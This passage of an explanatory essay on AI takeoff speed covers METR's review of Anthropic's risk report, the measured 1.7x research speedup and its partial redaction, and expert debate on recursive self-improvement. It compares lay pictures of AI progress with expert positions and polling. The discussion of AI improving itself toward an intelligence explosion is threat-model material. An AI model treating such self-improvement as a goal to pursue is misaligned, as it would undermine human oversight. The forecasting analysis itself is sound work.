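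Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

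Members of the public who read only the one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) learned that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, but not that this claim was limited to well-specified tasks.

People who expect a fast takeoff saw the finding as confirmation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, the complete loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process behind an intelligence explosion, could be less than a year away. By contrast, the scenario's forecasts of task length, a measure of what models can do, ran behind schedule.

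Others doubt that the speed-up will carry over to the rest of research. Kwa, who works at METR, argues that a huge rise in a company's code output may mean a much smaller rise in research, though this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work now takes 1/2 + 1/16 of the old time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous programming would only double the speed of research. To get past that limit, AI must also take over choosing experiments and interpreting results.

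Later in November, AI still lagged behind people on open-ended tasks such as grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor, one of the two originators of the "normal technology" view, told MIT Technology Review that this weakness was no surprise. The title of METR's next update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the relevant abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

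METR's finding fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's on one point in the older debate. Yudkowsky thought the stage when AI is only mediocre at improving AI might pass too quickly for anyone to notice. That stage has now lasted long enough for an outside evaluator to visit for eleven weeks and publish a report.

In Christiano's sketch of a takeoff, the second doubling of research speed comes about six months after the first. Anthropic is one company, and its speedup of 1.7 times isn't quite a doubling. But if that pattern started there in October 2026, METR should find progress at about four times the old pace on a repeat visit in spring 2027. If progress is still at twice the old pace, the company will have had a one-off boost, as one would expect on the "normal technology" view.

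### Lay pictures and their nearest expert positions

Few members of the public have a theory of takeoff, but the ways they talk about AI often resemble one.

| Lay picture | Nearest expert position | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that people improve | Narayanan and Kapoor: ordinary technical change over decades | They allow that AI's abilities may keep growing rapidly |
| A child that grows up and levels off | Erdil and Barnett: the software loop soon runs out | Their limit comes from chips and experiments, and has nothing to do with human ability |
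| A runaway train | AI Futures Project: self-improvement within a few years | Companies and weak governments drive the train, not AI research by AI |
| Another industrial revolution | Hanson: a new era of much faster growth | Hanson's transition takes about five years |
| Superintelligence a few years after human-level AI | Christiano: steep but continuous growth | People gave two dates and no account of what happens between them |

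Unlike the other analogies, the comparison of AI to a child implies that AI will stop near the human level, which hardly any specialist believes. The median AI researcher thinks it more likely than not that AI will be vastly better than people within thirty years of matching them. In October 2025, 61% of Americans told YouGov that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. This would be the widest gap between the public and the experts if it reflected a firm belief, but a majority leaned toward the opposite view when YouGov reversed the wording.

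Researchers and the American public both tend to doubt a fast takeoff, though they may do so for different reasons. Researchers' median estimate is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within two years of human-level AI, and few Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll thought the step would be quick. Researchers were told to assume that human-level AI existed, while some of the public may have thought that governments would step in or that machines would never get that far.

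The public and experts sometimes use the same word to mean different things. "Slow" can mean that the world economy doubles in four years (Christiano), that takeoff lasts decades (Bostrom), or that AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs by 2030 (LEAP). A person who tells a pollster that AI is advancing too slowly means none of these. "Rapid" in the LEAP scenarios is a level that AI reaches by 2030, so it describes a timeline, and someone could give that scenario a 100% probability and still expect no progress afterward. "Revolution" can refer to an economy that doubles within weeks (Hanson) or to a change that raises concern for the dignity of workers (Pope Leo).

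### Questions only experts have answered

Pollsters could ask the public some of the questions AI researchers have answered, almost unchanged, and compare the results. Two examples are how likely superintelligence is within two or thirty years of human-level AI, and whether the argument for an intelligence explosion sounds right. Neither question appears in the surveys of the general public covered here.

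Christiano's test would need rewording for a public survey, because few people have any feeling for growth of 19% a year. A pollster could instead ask whether ordinary life will change a great deal before AI becomes far cleverer than people, or only afterwards. That would lose the numbers but keep the part of the test that matters for whether people get any warning.

The quantity at the centre of the dispute, Davidson and colleagues' *r*, is harder to translate into lay terms. The software loop speeds up only if *r* is above 1. METR's factor of 2 has no lay counterpart either, because hardly anyone outside the companies can see how fast research is going. People do know from their own work whether a second improvement is harder to find than the first, and whether better tools make up for it. Asking them whether AI research will be like that would at least show whether they think *r* is above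 or below 1.
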